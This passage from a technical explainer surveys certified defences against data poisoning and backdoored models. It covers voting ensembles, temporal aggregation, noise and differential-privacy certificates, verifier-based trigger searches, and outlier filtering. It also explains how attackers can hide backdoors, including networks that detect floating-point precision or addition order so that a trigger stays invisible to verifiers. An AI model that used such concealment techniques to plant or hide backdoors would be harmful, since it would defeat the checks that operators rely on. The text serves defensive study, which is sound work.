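This makes the vote useful against backdoors, even when nobody knows the trigger. The models vote on each photograph as it arrives at the belt, with or without a yellow dot, and the certificate applies to that photograph. The plant could have a person check every object whose winning label has too small a lead. However, the certificate guarantees only the answer that clean training would have given. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the defence assumes the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data.

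### The price in accuracy

Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, so it is less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Levine and Feizi's individual models were right 56% of the time when the data was split into 50 parts and 35% of the time when it was split into 250. Voting makes up for some of this loss, but the ensemble with 50 parts reached only 70%, whereas an ordinary network trained on all the data gets well over 90%.

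More parts allow larger certificates, since an ensemble can never withstand more changes than half its number of models. But if the parts become too small, the models disagree more and the winning class's lead shrinks. At least half of the CIFAR-10 test images were classified correctly and certified against 9 changes with 50 parts, but against only 5 changes with 250 parts.

Training takes little extra computation because only one model uses each record. On one graphics processor, the 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total to train, and 1,200 models for handwritten digits took about 6.6 hours. Classification adds more computation than training does, because every model has to classify every object on the belt.

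Accuracy falls much less if the attacker can change only labels, as with the plant's dishonest contractor. The images are then trustworthy, so Levine and Feizi use all of them, without labels, to learn a shared set of features. Each model then learns the final step from the labels in its own part. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this version reached a clean accuracy of 89% and certified at least half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

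### Getting more out of the votes

The basic certificate assumes that every poisoned record takes a vote away from the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, avoid this pessimistic assumption by dividing the data into more, smaller parts and sending each part to several models. Each model still trains on the same share of the data as before, and a poisoned record reaches a known group of models. If some of those models already answer "paper", the attacker gains nothing from them, and the proof can take that into account. The method needs several times as many models.

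The table shows their results for both methods. "Certified" means that the answer is correct and provably stays the same after the stated number of insertions or deletions.

| Data | Method | Models | Clean accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Partition aggregation | 1,200 | 95.75% | 92.11% at 100 changes, 61.78% at 400 |
| Handwritten digits | Finite aggregation | 38,400 | 95.94% | 92.97% at 100, 64.34% at 400 |
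| CIFAR-10 | Partition aggregation | 50 | 70.15% | 46.44% at 10, 19.36% at 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Partition aggregation | 250 | 55.84% | 44.31% at 10, 34.01% at 20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 70.44% | 50.31% at 10, 19.93% at 20 |
| Traffic signs | Partition aggregation | 50 | 88.80% | 74.15% at 10 |
| Traffic signs | Finite aggregation | 1,600 | 88.64% | 76.26% at 10 |

On CIFAR-10, using 32 times as many models raises the share of test images certified against 10 changes by only about 4 percentage points. The certified shares assume the attacker can make the full number of changes separately for each test image. A single set of changes that has to work against all the images at once does less harm. With 50 models and one change on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues certified 67.85% of images individually but proved that overall accuracy stays at or above 68.79%.

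Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, also use the models' scores for labels other than their first choice, which a simple vote ignores. The first round finds the two labels with the most votes, and in the second round every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. In the earlier example, "battery" had 60 votes, "paper" 30 and "metal" 10. If all the models that answered "paper" or "metal" rank "battery" second, it wins the run-off 70 to 30. It can then withstand 20 changes instead of 15, provided it wins ties. The proof is more complicated because the attacker can also try to eliminate "battery" in the first round, or get "metal" into the run-off and have it win there. In this example, either would take more than 20 changes.

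Adding a run-off to finite aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. In some cases, a run-off with ordinary partitions beat finite aggregation while using about one thirty-second of the training compute, so the run-off is the better improvement to try first.

### Voting by date

*Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* limits when an attack can happen instead of how many records it can change. An attack's "earliness" is the time from the first poisoned record to the end of data collection, and its "duration" is the time from the first poisoned record to the last. Within those dates, the attacker may insert or remove any number of records.

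The defence, temporal aggregation, trains one model per period and takes a vote among the most recent ones. For example, the plant could train a new model every month on that month's photographs and use the latest 24. Suppose 18 of them answer "battery", 5 "paper" and 1 "metal". An attack that began within the last 6 months can affect only the 6 newest models. Even if all 6 switch from "battery" to "paper", "battery" still wins by 12 votes to 11. If the attack began 7 months ago, a seventh model could switch and "battery" could lose by 11 to 12, so the proof fails.

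An attack of limited duration may have happened at any time in the past. If each model trains on only one month of data, an attack within 6 calendar months again affects at most 6 models. If each model trains on the latest 3 months, the attack affects up to 8, because photographs from its last month are also used to train the next two models. In general, if each model trains on n periods of data, an attack that lasts τ periods can affect up to τ + n − 1 models.

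*Temporal Robustness against Data poisoning* tested the method on 191,939 dated news headlines in 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month had a clean accuracy of 54%. With 24 monthly models, accuracy fell only slightly, and a sizeable share of the predictions provably withstood attacks that had started up to 8 to 11 months earlier or lasted up to 6 to 9 months. A company that already retrains every month can keep its old models, so it needs almost no extra training. All the models in the experiment shared a pretrained language model that turned headlines into numbers. A backdoor in that shared component could affect every vote, so the certificate depends on it being clean.

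The method also assumes that attackers cannot set timestamps directly. They can still block a genuine upload and resubmit it later, which counts as a removal on the original date and an insertion on the later one.

In temporal aggregation, time is a date attached to each record, whereas in a temporal-logic formula it is the order of states in a run. The aggregation theorem compares two datasets that differ only within a range of dates. This is still a two-run property, but the budget limits the dates of the changed records instead of their number. Temporal logic can help with the assumption about timestamps, since a monitor can enforce the rule "whenever a record enters the dataset, its recorded date is today's date". If the plant would notice a takeover within 10 days and then stop it, the attack could affect at most two monthly models.

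### Adding noise to the training data

Randomised smoothing defines the model's answer as the label that comes up most often when training is repeated with random noise. The noise makes a small change by the attacker hard to distinguish from chance, so the change cannot much affect how often each label comes up.

Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues applied this to changed labels in 2020. In a simplified version with two labels, "battery" and "paper", the program flips each label with 30% probability before each training run. If the attacker changes one label, the probability of any particular noisy dataset changes by a factor of at most 0.7/0.3, or 7/3. Suppose that 1% of the models trained on noisy copies of the original data predict "paper" for some battery. After r changed labels, that share is at most 1% · (7/3)ʳ, which is about 30% for r = 4 and 69% for r = 5. The majority prediction therefore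 remains "battery" after four changes, and possibly after more.

Rosenfeld and colleagues used a more precise calculation and restricted the learner to linear classifiers, for which they could work out the average result without training many models. Levine and Feizi compared this noise method with their own voting method for label changes, using handwritten digits. The noise method had a clean accuracy below 60% and certified fewer than half of the images against 200 changed labels. The voting method certified at least half of the images against more than 600 changed labels, with a clean accuracy above 93%.

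For backdoors, Maurice Weber and colleagues proposed RAB, which adds Gaussian noise to every training image and to the test input. Its attack budget is the total Euclidean distance by which the attacker moves the training images, which is ε√m if m images each move by ε. Levine and Feizi report that the largest certificate in RAB's original version, for 13,007 images of ones and sevens, was a total distance of 2. That covers four images changed by 1 each, where 1 is the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

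### Combining subsets, noise and f-divergences

Rose and Oprea combined noise with random subsets. Their program draws a small random subset of the training data, adds noise to its images and labels, trains a model on it, and classifies a noisy copy of the test input. It repeats this thousands of times and returns the most common label. Each subset leaves out most of the poisoned data, and the noise weakens the effect of the rest.

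The certificate is based on how far an attack could shift the distribution of noisy datasets. This shift can be measured with an f-divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. For distributions with densities p and q, it is the average of f(p/q) under q, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. With f(u) = ½|u − 1|, the divergence is the total variation, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two distributions.

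The possible subsets are far too numerous to examine one by one, but it is enough to group them by the number s of poisoned records they contain. When the attacker moves each poisoned image by at most ε, leaves labels and test inputs alone, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the total variation is at most

Σₛ P(s) · (2Φ(ε√s / 2σ) − 1)

where P(s) is the probability of drawing s poisoned records and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

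In the plant example, each subset has 100 photographs, 200 of the 20,000 photographs are poisoned, and ε = σ = 0.5. A subset contains one poisoned photograph on average, and the sum is about 0.29. If 90% of the models predict "battery", at least 61% still do so after the attack, so the prediction is certified. Without noise, the engineer has to discount every subset that contains a poisoned photograph, which is 63% of them. The guaranteed share of votes is then only 27%, which is too low to certify the prediction.

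A backdoor attacker may also change the test input. If that change can also be as large as 0.5, √s in the formula becomes √(s + 1) and the sum rises to about 0.50. The guaranteed share is then 40%, so this version of the proof fails. Rose and Oprea mostly use hockey-stick divergences, another family of f-divergences, which give tighter certificates than total variation alone.

Earlier methods each handled part of this problem. Plain subsampling doesn't account for how little a record may have changed, and RAB keeps every poisoned record in the training set. The new framework can also combine different kinds of noise without a new proof for each combination. One test used correctly labelled poison on the ones and sevens and let the attacker move each poisoned image and the test image by 1. RAB gave no useful certificate when the attacker controlled 0.5% of the training images, while Rose and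 Oprea still certified over 45% of test images at 2%, or about 260 training images.

The noise helps only against slight changes. On the full set of digits, allowing each image to change by a distance of 2 reduced the certificate almost to that of plain subsampling. A yellow dot of 3 × 3 pixels on a medium-grey battery changes 27 colour values by about half their range, a distance of 2.6. Label noise helped even less, improving on plain subsampling only for datasets with two classes. The framework covers replaced records but not inserted or deleted ones. The plant could treat an insertion as the replacement of a reserved empty slot, but the size of that change would be unlimited, so the noise would not help.

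Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each digit experiment and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. Because they estimate vote shares from these models, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, an error that fixed partitions don't have. Wang and colleagues criticise randomised methods for this because the errors add up over time. A plant that certifies 1,000 objects a day could expect up to one false certificate per day.

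### Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy was invented to protect the people in a dataset, by ensuring that nobody can tell from the output whether a given person's record was included. The same property limits what a poisoned record can do. A randomised training algorithm M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set B of outcomes,

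P(M(D) in B) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in B)

Here ε measures privacy loss, so smaller values mean stronger protection. For k changed records, applying the inequality k times gives a factor of e^(kε).

Let p₁ be the probability, over the randomness of training, that the model gives the top label for some photograph, and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. After k changes, the first is at least e^(−kε) · p₁ and the second at most e^(kε) · p₂. The top label therefore stays ahead if

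p₁ / p₂ > e^(2kε)

With p₁ = 0.9, p₂ = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the ratio is 9 and the right-hand side is e^k. Since e² ≈ 7.4 is below 9 and e³ ≈ 20.1 is above it, the certificate is k = 2.

This rule is simple, but it certifies fewer changes than it could because it does not use the fact that probabilities add up to 1. In the example, the labels other than the top one have a total probability of 0.1, which three changes can raise to at most 0.1 · e^1.5 ≈ 0.45. The top label keeps more than half of the probability, so the prediction withstands three changes.

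Practical private training usually satisfies only a weaker definition, which adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. The standard algorithm, DP-SGD, picks each batch at random, limits the size of each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to their sum. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, show how to get a tight certificate from it. They describe the algorithm by its whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. If δ(ε) is the profile for k changes, the prediction is safe when

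max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1

The first term is a lower bound on the top label's probability after the attack, and the second is a lower bound on the probability of not getting the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the top label must still be more likely than the runner-up. For the pure privacy guarantee in the example, this condition also gives k = 3.

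Profiles of separate steps can be combined numerically. Saxena and colleagues combine private training with noise on the test input in this way, so that one certificate covers both the poison set and a small trigger. They tested such combinations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

They also report an error in a 2023 certificate for DP-SGD by Shijie Liu and colleagues, whose analysis overlooked that several poisoned records can together shift the gradient sum further than one can. Anyone who relies on a certificate should therefore check its proof as well as its output.

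Privacy certificates require training many models to estimate p₁ and p₂, and the noise in training lowers clean accuracy. Each additional pass through the data also weakens the certificate. The guarantee applies to the most probable label over many runs. If the plant installs a single model from one run, the proof gives only a lower bound on the chance of the right answer, about 73% after two changes in the example.

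### Attackers who react to the model

When a plant retrains its model continually, an attacker can watch what the current model does and choose the next photographs accordingly.

The partition certificate covers this case. It holds for every set of 15 changes, however and whenever the attacker chose them, provided that the honest records do not depend on the attack. The same is true of temporal aggregation within its range of dates. The privacy certificate above, however, compares two datasets fixed before training drew its noise. An attacker who sees a partly trained model learns something about that noise and can adapt the next records to it. The engineer then needs a privacy guarantee that explicitly allows later data to depend on earlier outputs.

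For a simple learner, a direct bound is possible. Suppose that the plant keeps a running average θ of a sensor reading z between 0 and 1 and updates it with each new object:

θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz

The attacker's effect is the gap between the average when some readings are replaced and the average when all are honest. Each reading multiplies this gap by 1 − η, and a replaced reading can then add at most η. After k replacements, the gap is at most 1 − (1 − η)ᵏ, whatever the attacker has seen. With η = 0.01 and k = 10, that is about 0.096. The attacker does best by sending all ten just before the plant uses the average, since later honest readings reduce the gap.

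This argument does not carry over directly to neural networks, where early poison also changes the effect of later honest records. *Keeping Up with Dynamic Attackers* (Avinandan Bose and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for certifying learners against adaptive online poisoning and demonstrates it on mean estimation and binary classification, both far simpler than the plant's sorter.

### When the attacker can supply thousands of records

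A certificate for 15 records gives no guarantee against an attacker who supplies thousands, although such an attack may still fail. To withstand the 400 photographs from the public source, the plant would need a lead of about 800 votes, and so at least 800 models. Each would train on about 25 photographs, which is probably too few for a model to learn from scratch but might be enough if the models share a feature extractor trained on data the attacker could not tamper with, as in the experiment with news headlines.

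Better voting rules may do little to change this. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of poisoned records any learner can tolerate is roughly the size of the dataset divided by the number of clean records the most efficient learner needs. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation and finite aggregation are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided they use the most efficient learner for each part. If the plant's task needs 200 clean photographs, the conjectured limit for a dataset of 20,000 is on the order of 100 poisoned photographs.

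The plant can count malicious suppliers instead of malicious photographs. Suppose it has 100 independent suppliers and trains one model on each supplier's photographs. If 60 models vote "battery", the other two labels get 30 and 10 votes, and ties go to "battery", then any 15 suppliers could be malicious and send a million photographs each without changing the answer. However, each model learns from only one supplier's cameras and objects, which will probably make it less accurate. The plant also has to verify who the suppliers are, because one attacker with 16 accounts would exceed the limit of 15.

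## Checking a trained model for a backdoor with a verifier

All the certificates so far require control over training. If the plant buys or downloads its sorter, it has only the finished function f, with its architecture and parameters. It can prove nothing about the poison set, but it can check whether f has a trigger. The check covers the whole function, so it applies whether a backdoor came from poisoned records, edited weights or an extra branch in the architecture.

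### One trigger for every photograph

Let T be a family of triggers, such as every colouring of a 3 × 3 patch at every position. Let S be a sample of battery photographs, and let x ⊕ τ be the photograph x with the trigger τ stamped on it. The model has a trigger for this sample if

∃τ ∈ T. ∀x ∈ S. f(x ⊕ τ) = "paper"

In words, there is one trigger that makes the model label every photograph in the sample "paper". To prove that there is none, a verifier has to establish the opposite:

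∀τ ∈ T. ∃x ∈ S. f(x ⊕ τ) ≠ "paper"

Most verifiers for neural networks check a different property, local robustness, which concerns one input at a time. A model is locally robust at x if no permitted change to x alters its label. An attacker who can choose a separate change for each photograph needs only

∀x ∈ S. ∃τ ∈ T. f(x ⊕ τ) = "paper"

The two quantifiers have swapped places, which makes this condition much weaker. Suppose the trigger is a single pixel with brightness t between 0 and 1, and S contains photographs of two batteries. The model labels the first battery "paper" if t < 0.3 and the second "paper" if t > 0.6. The model is not locally robust at either photograph, but no single t gets both labeled "paper", so this sample has no trigger. If the model instead labeled the second battery "paper" for t > 0.2, then t = 0.25 would be a trigger.

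A proof of local robustness can rule out a trigger only if it covers changes as large as the trigger makes. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.141 in Euclidean distance. The yellow dot trigger changes a photograph of the same size by about 2.6, which is too large for that certification to cover.

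Finding triggers is also harder in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies the case where x can be any input in a region, not just a member of a sample. For ReLU networks, verifying a property such as local robustness is co-NP-complete. Deciding whether a trigger exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete if each trigger pixel has finitely many possible values, one level higher in the hierarchy of complexity classes. Unless that hierarchy collapses, which most experts doubt, no method can settle every case with a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier.

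Using a finite sample reduces the problem's complexity to that of searching for an adversarial example, because anyone who guesses the right trigger can confirm it by running the model on each photograph. The two methods below therefore use samples, so their proofs cover only the sampled photographs. Any claim about other photographs is a statistical inference.

### Finding a trigger with a solver

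*VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues, 2022) breaks the question into problems for two existing solvers, Marabou and nnenum, which determine whether a network can produce a given output from a given set of inputs. Each problem covers one image, one patch position and one target label. VPN fixes the pixels outside the patch and leaves those inside it as unknowns, and the solver searches for values that make the network output the target label.

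If the solver proves that no such pixel values exist, no patch at that position can give this image that label. If it finds some, VPN stamps the same patch on the rest of the sample and counts the images on which it fails. If it fails on at most k images, a limit the user sets in advance, VPN returns the patch. Otherwise, VPN excludes that exact combination of pixel values and runs the solver again.

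A counterexample to the claim "this model has no trigger" is therefore a trigger. The engineer can stamp its pixel values on new photographs and measure the attack success rate directly.

VPN declares the model free of poisoning once it has found k + 1 images for which no position and no label yields a trigger. This is valid because a trigger that misses at most k images must work on at least one of any k + 1 images. However, a greyscale patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 256⁹, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible colourings, so excluding them one at a time may never finish. VPN therefore stops each search after a time limit (30 minutes in the experiments on digits) and treats an unfinished search as if it had ruled out every trigger. The verdict "free of poisoning" is a proof only if no search ran out of time.

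In the digit experiments, Sun and colleagues used 16 images and set k to 15, so VPN stopped as soon as a patch worked on a single image. The solver therefore checked only whether some patch worked on at least one image, and they had to measure afterwards whether the patch worked as a trigger in general. The patches often did work in general. For two poisoned networks with ten layers of 10 or 20 units, the patches that VPN found had success rates of about 95% to 97%, though they did not always match the planted white square in colour or even in position.

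Both networks are tiny. For larger ones, Sun and colleagues propose training a small model on the same data, finding a trigger for the small model, and testing that trigger on the large one. If the data contain a backdoor, both models should learn it. The patches found for the two small networks had success rates of 40% to 81% on two convolutional networks, the larger of which had about 746,000 parameters. On traffic signs, nnenum took 85 minutes to find a patch for a network with about 140,000 parameters. With the patch, that network classified just over 30% of the test images as "turn right", and a network with about 494,000 parameters did so for 60%.

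An engineer can measure a transferred trigger on the large model, so no theory is needed to support it. But a proof of absence for the small network doesn't establish absence in the large one. If the plant's limit were a success rate of 50%, the traffic-sign patch would be within the limit on the small network and over it on the large one. Sun and colleagues suggest that theories of transfer, or methods that build a simplified model of a large network, could extend a proof from one model to another, but they did not do this. A plant that has only the finished model may also lack the data to train a small one.

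VPN also found triggers in clean models. One patch succeeded 57% of the time on one small, unpoisoned digit network and 68% of the time on the other. These triggers did not transfer to the clean convolutional networks, perhaps because they depended on the structure of the small ones. A trigger that a solver finds is therefore a real weakness, but not evidence that anyone planted it.

### From a sample to a success rate

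A trigger that works 90% of the time will usually fail on at least one image in a large sample, so a proof that no trigger works on every image in the sample does little to rule out such a trigger. *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (Pham and Sun, 2022) solves this by checking many small random samples.

Suppose some trigger in the family has a success rate q. It works on all of m randomly chosen images with probability qᵐ, which is about 0.35 for q = 0.9 and m = 10. Call a sample of ten images trigger-free if no trigger in the family works on all ten. The probability that a sample is trigger-free is then at most about 0.65. If the engineer draws ten samples independently, the probability that all of them are trigger-free is at most 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.4%. So if a verifier proves all ten samples trigger-free, the engineer can conclude that no trigger in the family has a success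 rate of 90% or more. If such a trigger does exist, the engineer will wrongly reach this conclusion at most about 1.4% of the time.

The calculation covers every trigger in the family at once, because each proof rules out all of them for its sample. It does not give the probability that the model has been backdoored, which would also depend on how likely a backdoor was before the check.

The number of samples needed rises steeply as triggers become less reliable. The table shows how many samples must all be proved free of triggers to bring the probability below 1%.

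| Success rate to rule out | Samples of 5 images | Samples of 10 images |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 11 |
| 80% | 12 | 41 |
| 50% | 146 | About 4,700 |
| 20% | About 14,400 | About 45 million |

For the recycling plant, a trigger that gets one battery in five past the sorter is already dangerous, so the last row of the table applies. Smaller samples look better in the table, but it is harder to prove that each one is free of triggers. With one image per sample, the verifier would have to prove that the image resists every possible patch, which is false for many images.

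To check a sample, Pham and Sun take each patch position in turn and treat the patch pixels as unknowns shared by all the images. They use DeepPoly, which bounds each unit's output above and below by linear functions of the previous layer's outputs. This gives linear constraints that any successful trigger must satisfy. If the constraints contradict each other at every position, the sample has no trigger. Otherwise, a solution to the constraints may be an artefact of the loose bounds, so the program tests it on the real network. If the solution doesn't work as a trigger, the program searches for one that does by numerical optimisation. The check is sound, but it is incomplete because it returns "unknown" if this search also fails.

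The verifier will return "unknown" for some samples even when the model is clean, so requiring a proof for every sample would be too strict. Pham and Sun instead use a sequential test, which draws samples until the evidence is strong enough either way. A trigger that works 90% of the time would leave at most 41% of five-image samples free of triggers. If the verifier can prove clearly more than 41% of the samples free, the model has no such trigger, subject to a small chance of error. Because the test tolerates unknowns, it is slower in the easy cases. With their settings, it needs 95 samples even if they all pass, whereas the direct calculation needs 6.

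### The sizes of model these methods can handle

Pham and Sun tested their method on handwritten digits, with a 3 × 3 pixel patch as the trigger. They first checked 51 networks for each of the ten target labels, using a single fixed sample of 100 images, and proved in 455 of the 510 cases that no trigger works on all 100 images. This is a weak result, because a trigger that works on 90% of images would fail on about ten of the sample, so the proof doesn't rule it out. The statistical version gives a more useful guarantee, but they ran it only on six small networks.

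| Check | Largest network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| VPN's search for a trigger | About 140,000 parameters | Found a patch with a success rate of just over 30% |
| Pham and Sun, no trigger works on the whole fixed sample | About 2.9 million parameters | Proved for all ten labels, in about 4 hours |
| Pham and Sun, no trigger with a 90% success rate | About 50,000 parameters | Accepted for all ten labels, in an average of 5.7 hours |

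At the speed in the last row, 14,400 samples would take up to five weeks for each target label. Like VPN, the method also found triggers with a success rate of at least 80% for two labels in one of the clean networks.

Pham and Sun then trained 45 networks on poisoned data. The backdoor reached an 80% success rate in 33 of them, and in all 33 the optimisation step recovered the exact white square. This test favoured the method, because they ran it on images for which the planted trigger was known to work.

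There seems to be no tool from 2025 or 2026 that proves the absence of triggers for larger networks. In September 2026, Wurm still cited Pham and Sun for a procedure to prove that triggers are absent. Certification of local robustness has advanced much further and, according to Murray, now reaches models with billions of parameters.

### Triggers outside the family

A proof for 3 × 3 patches does not cover a 5 × 5 patch. It does cover smaller triggers and scattered pixels inside the square if all the images have the same values at the pixels the trigger leaves unchanged, because the verifier allows every pixel in the square to take any value. If the images differ at those pixels, the patch overwrites them and so makes a different change from the attacker's. Pham and Sun suggest using a square large enough to contain any trigger of unusual shape, but a larger square gives looser bounds and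 more "unknown" results.

Both methods also assume that the trigger appears in the same place on every image. If the plant's model responds to a dot only when it is on the end of the battery, the dot's position in the image varies from photograph to photograph. There may then be no single position that triggers the backdoor on every image in a sample, so the proof can succeed even though the model has a backdoor.

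The choice of images can hide a backdoor too. Suppose the dot makes the model label batteries as "paper" but has no effect on glass or metal. If the sample includes all classes, the trigger fails on the glass and metal, so the verifier correctly reports that no trigger works on every image. Pham and Sun avoid this by drawing the sample only from the class the attacker wants to change, which is why S contains only batteries. If the attacker would accept any wrong label, the condition becomes f(x ⊕ τ) ≠ "battery", which they expect to be harder to solve because it allows several alternatives.

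An attacker can also use a trigger other than a patch, such as a faint picture blended into the whole photograph. A verifier can handle this trigger if the blending strength is known, because blending is a linear operation. Reflections are harder to describe, since a formula for them would have to specify where the reflection falls in each image. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) defines a trigger as any function from inputs to inputs that has certain properties, and notes that the size of the change cannot always be stated for triggers that warp the image slightly.

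The attacker may also use a different change for each input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that let a malicious trainer produce much stronger adversarial examples, at will, than anyone else could. This attack requires only that each input have some change that works, which is a weaker condition than having one trigger that works on every input, so a proof that no such trigger exists does not rule it out. Such a model would fail a local robustness check, but so do many honestly trained models.

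### A model that behaves differently on the belt

Even a proof for the right family can be wrong about the deployed machine, because verifiers usually treat f as a mathematical function of real numbers, while a computer rounds after almost every operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use this difference to hide a backdoor. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the mathematical function, from practical soundness, which concerns the outputs of the running program.

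Their simplest example is the sum

2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴

which is 1 in exact arithmetic. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. Up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 it can represent every whole number, but the next one it can represent is 16,777,218. The result of 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between these two, and the standard rounding rule takes it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then leaves 0. A 64-bit number has 53 significant digits, so it stores 16,777,217 exactly and the sum is 1.

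A single unit in a network can compute this sum and so detect the precision of the machine. The attacker connects its output to the rest of the network so that one value leaves the model alone and the other changes its answers. Szász and colleagues built two such networks for handwritten digits:

| Network | Accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic | Accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in 32-bit | 0.11% | 98.11% |
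| Misbehaves in 64-bit | 98.11% | 0.11% |

If the plant bought the first network, verified it in 64-bit arithmetic and ran it in 32-bit, the failure would be obvious within minutes. But the detector can switch on any behaviour, so an attacker could use it to activate the yellow-dot backdoor only in 32-bit arithmetic. The sorter would then keep its clean accuracy on the belt, and the verifier, working in 64-bit, would find no trigger.

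The order of additions can serve as a detector too. In 64-bit arithmetic, (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, because each 1 is lost to rounding, while (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ gives the exact sum, 2⁵³ + 2. *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) uses this sum to show how interval arithmetic fails. A verifier that adds the two ones first never rounds, so its interval contains only the exact sum. A machine that adds them to 2⁵³ one at a time outputs 2⁵³, which lies outside that interval.

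The order depends on details that few engineers record, such as batch size. When Szász and colleagues ran one of their networks on a graphics processor with PyTorch, its accuracy was 98.11% on images classified in batches of ten and 0.11% on images classified one at a time. An engineer might well test the plant's sorter in batches, even though it will classify objects one at a time as they reach the belt.

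Szász and colleagues tried eight verifiers, including DeepPoly, on the first 100 digits of a test set. All eight detected the easiest of three order-based backdoors but missed the hardest one and the precision backdoor. The hardest order-based backdoor, however, did not activate in any of the eight environments tested. The verifiers were checking local robustness, but a trigger check that relies on the same bounds can miss backdoors in the same way.

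Inspecting the parameters would reveal a weight of 16,777,216, but its absence proves little because several layers of smaller weights can multiply to an equally large number. Murray produced false certificates by adding one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and cancelling it in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic, rounding at that size loses the small differences between scores. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and a formally verified certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that altered the label. On a CIFAR-10 model modified the same way, 370 certificates were false. The same search found no false certificates for the unmodified models, so rounding is mainly a concern when an attacker may have chosen the weights.

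### Proofs that cover the hardware

Szász and colleagues recommend verifying the network for the environment in which it will run. If that environment always performs the same operations in the same order, interval bounds that follow this order, with the same precision and rounding, are practically sound. The release gate can then enforce a formula written for the plant:

G (phase = deploy → (fingerprint of the model, environment) = the pair that the verifier checked)

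Here "environment" includes the chip, the software libraries, the numerical precision and the batch size. A monitor can compare these settings with the verified ones, but parallel hardware can still vary the order of additions from run to run. *TAO* (2025) mentions tools that recover the order a system uses and libraries that make it reproducible, but says that eliminating the variation slows computation significantly and takes significant engineering work.

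Another approach is to verify the program that implements the network instead of the mathematical function. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that the usual file formats for exchanging networks omit necessary implementation details. A few studies therefore write the network as a program, usually in C, and apply software verification to it. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative, and its rounding error can be bounded in advance.

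If the order is unknown, the proof has to allow for all of them. In February 2026, Szász announced two verifiers designed to do this, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, but had not yet published them. Murray has a working method for local robustness. Let M be the lead of the top label's score over a rival's, as the machine computes it for x. Let L be the most that this lead can change per unit of distance in exact arithmetic, and let ε be the largest permitted change to x. The certificate requires, for every rival,

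M − L·ε − E > 0

where E is an upper bound on the rounding error in the lead, at x and at any permitted alternative combined. The bound on E holds for every order of additions. Murray's certifier rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per image. It handles only networks of fully connected layers, and in 16-bit arithmetic the rounding bounds become too large to be useful.

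An engineer could add the same kind of margin to the trigger property. For every τ in T, the verifier would have to find a photograph in S for which some other label beats "paper" by more than the possible rounding error. The proof would then hold for the machine at the belt, but the verifier would also return more "unknown" results, which already limit the method to small networks.

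## Testing for poison and backdoors without a proof

Solver-based checks for triggers have reached networks of about 3 million parameters, but language models have billions. Developers of large models therefore rely on tests of the training data, the finished parameters, the values the model computes as it runs, or the training procedure. Every test assumes that poison differs from ordinary data, or a backdoor from ordinary behaviour, in some particular way, so its error rate means little if an attacker can avoid that difference.

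### Outliers in the training data

Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry published the spectral signatures method in 2018. It assumes that poisoned records stand out inside a network trained on them. At the plant, an engineer would apply it like this:

1. Train the sorter on the suspect dataset.
2. For each photograph labelled "paper", record φ(x), the list of numbers computed just before the final classification step, and subtract the average of these lists.
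3. Find the direction v along which the lists vary most.
4. Score each photograph by its squared distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring photographs, 1.5 times as many as the suspected number of poisoned ones. Repeat this for the other labels and retrain.

Suppose a share ε of the "paper" photographs is poisoned, and the average φ(x) of the poisoned ones lies at a distance Δ from that of the clean ones. If both groups are equally spread out, then along the line between the two averages

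total variance = ordinary variance + ε(1 − ε)Δ²

If the ordinary variance along this line is 1 and Δ = 10, then 100 poisoned photographs among 5,000 (ε = 2%) raise the total variance to about 3. Suppose clean photographs vary most between newspaper and cardboard, with a variance of 2. The variance along the poison's line is larger, so v points towards the poison, and poisoned photographs score about 96 while clean ones score about 1. With only 10 poisoned photographs, the total variance is 1.2, so v points from newspaper to cardboard and the engineer deletes unusual cardboard photographs. In this example the method needs at least 51 poisoned photographs. Some backdoors need no more than that, as the face-recognition attack with about 50 images showed.

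### The arithmetic of filtering

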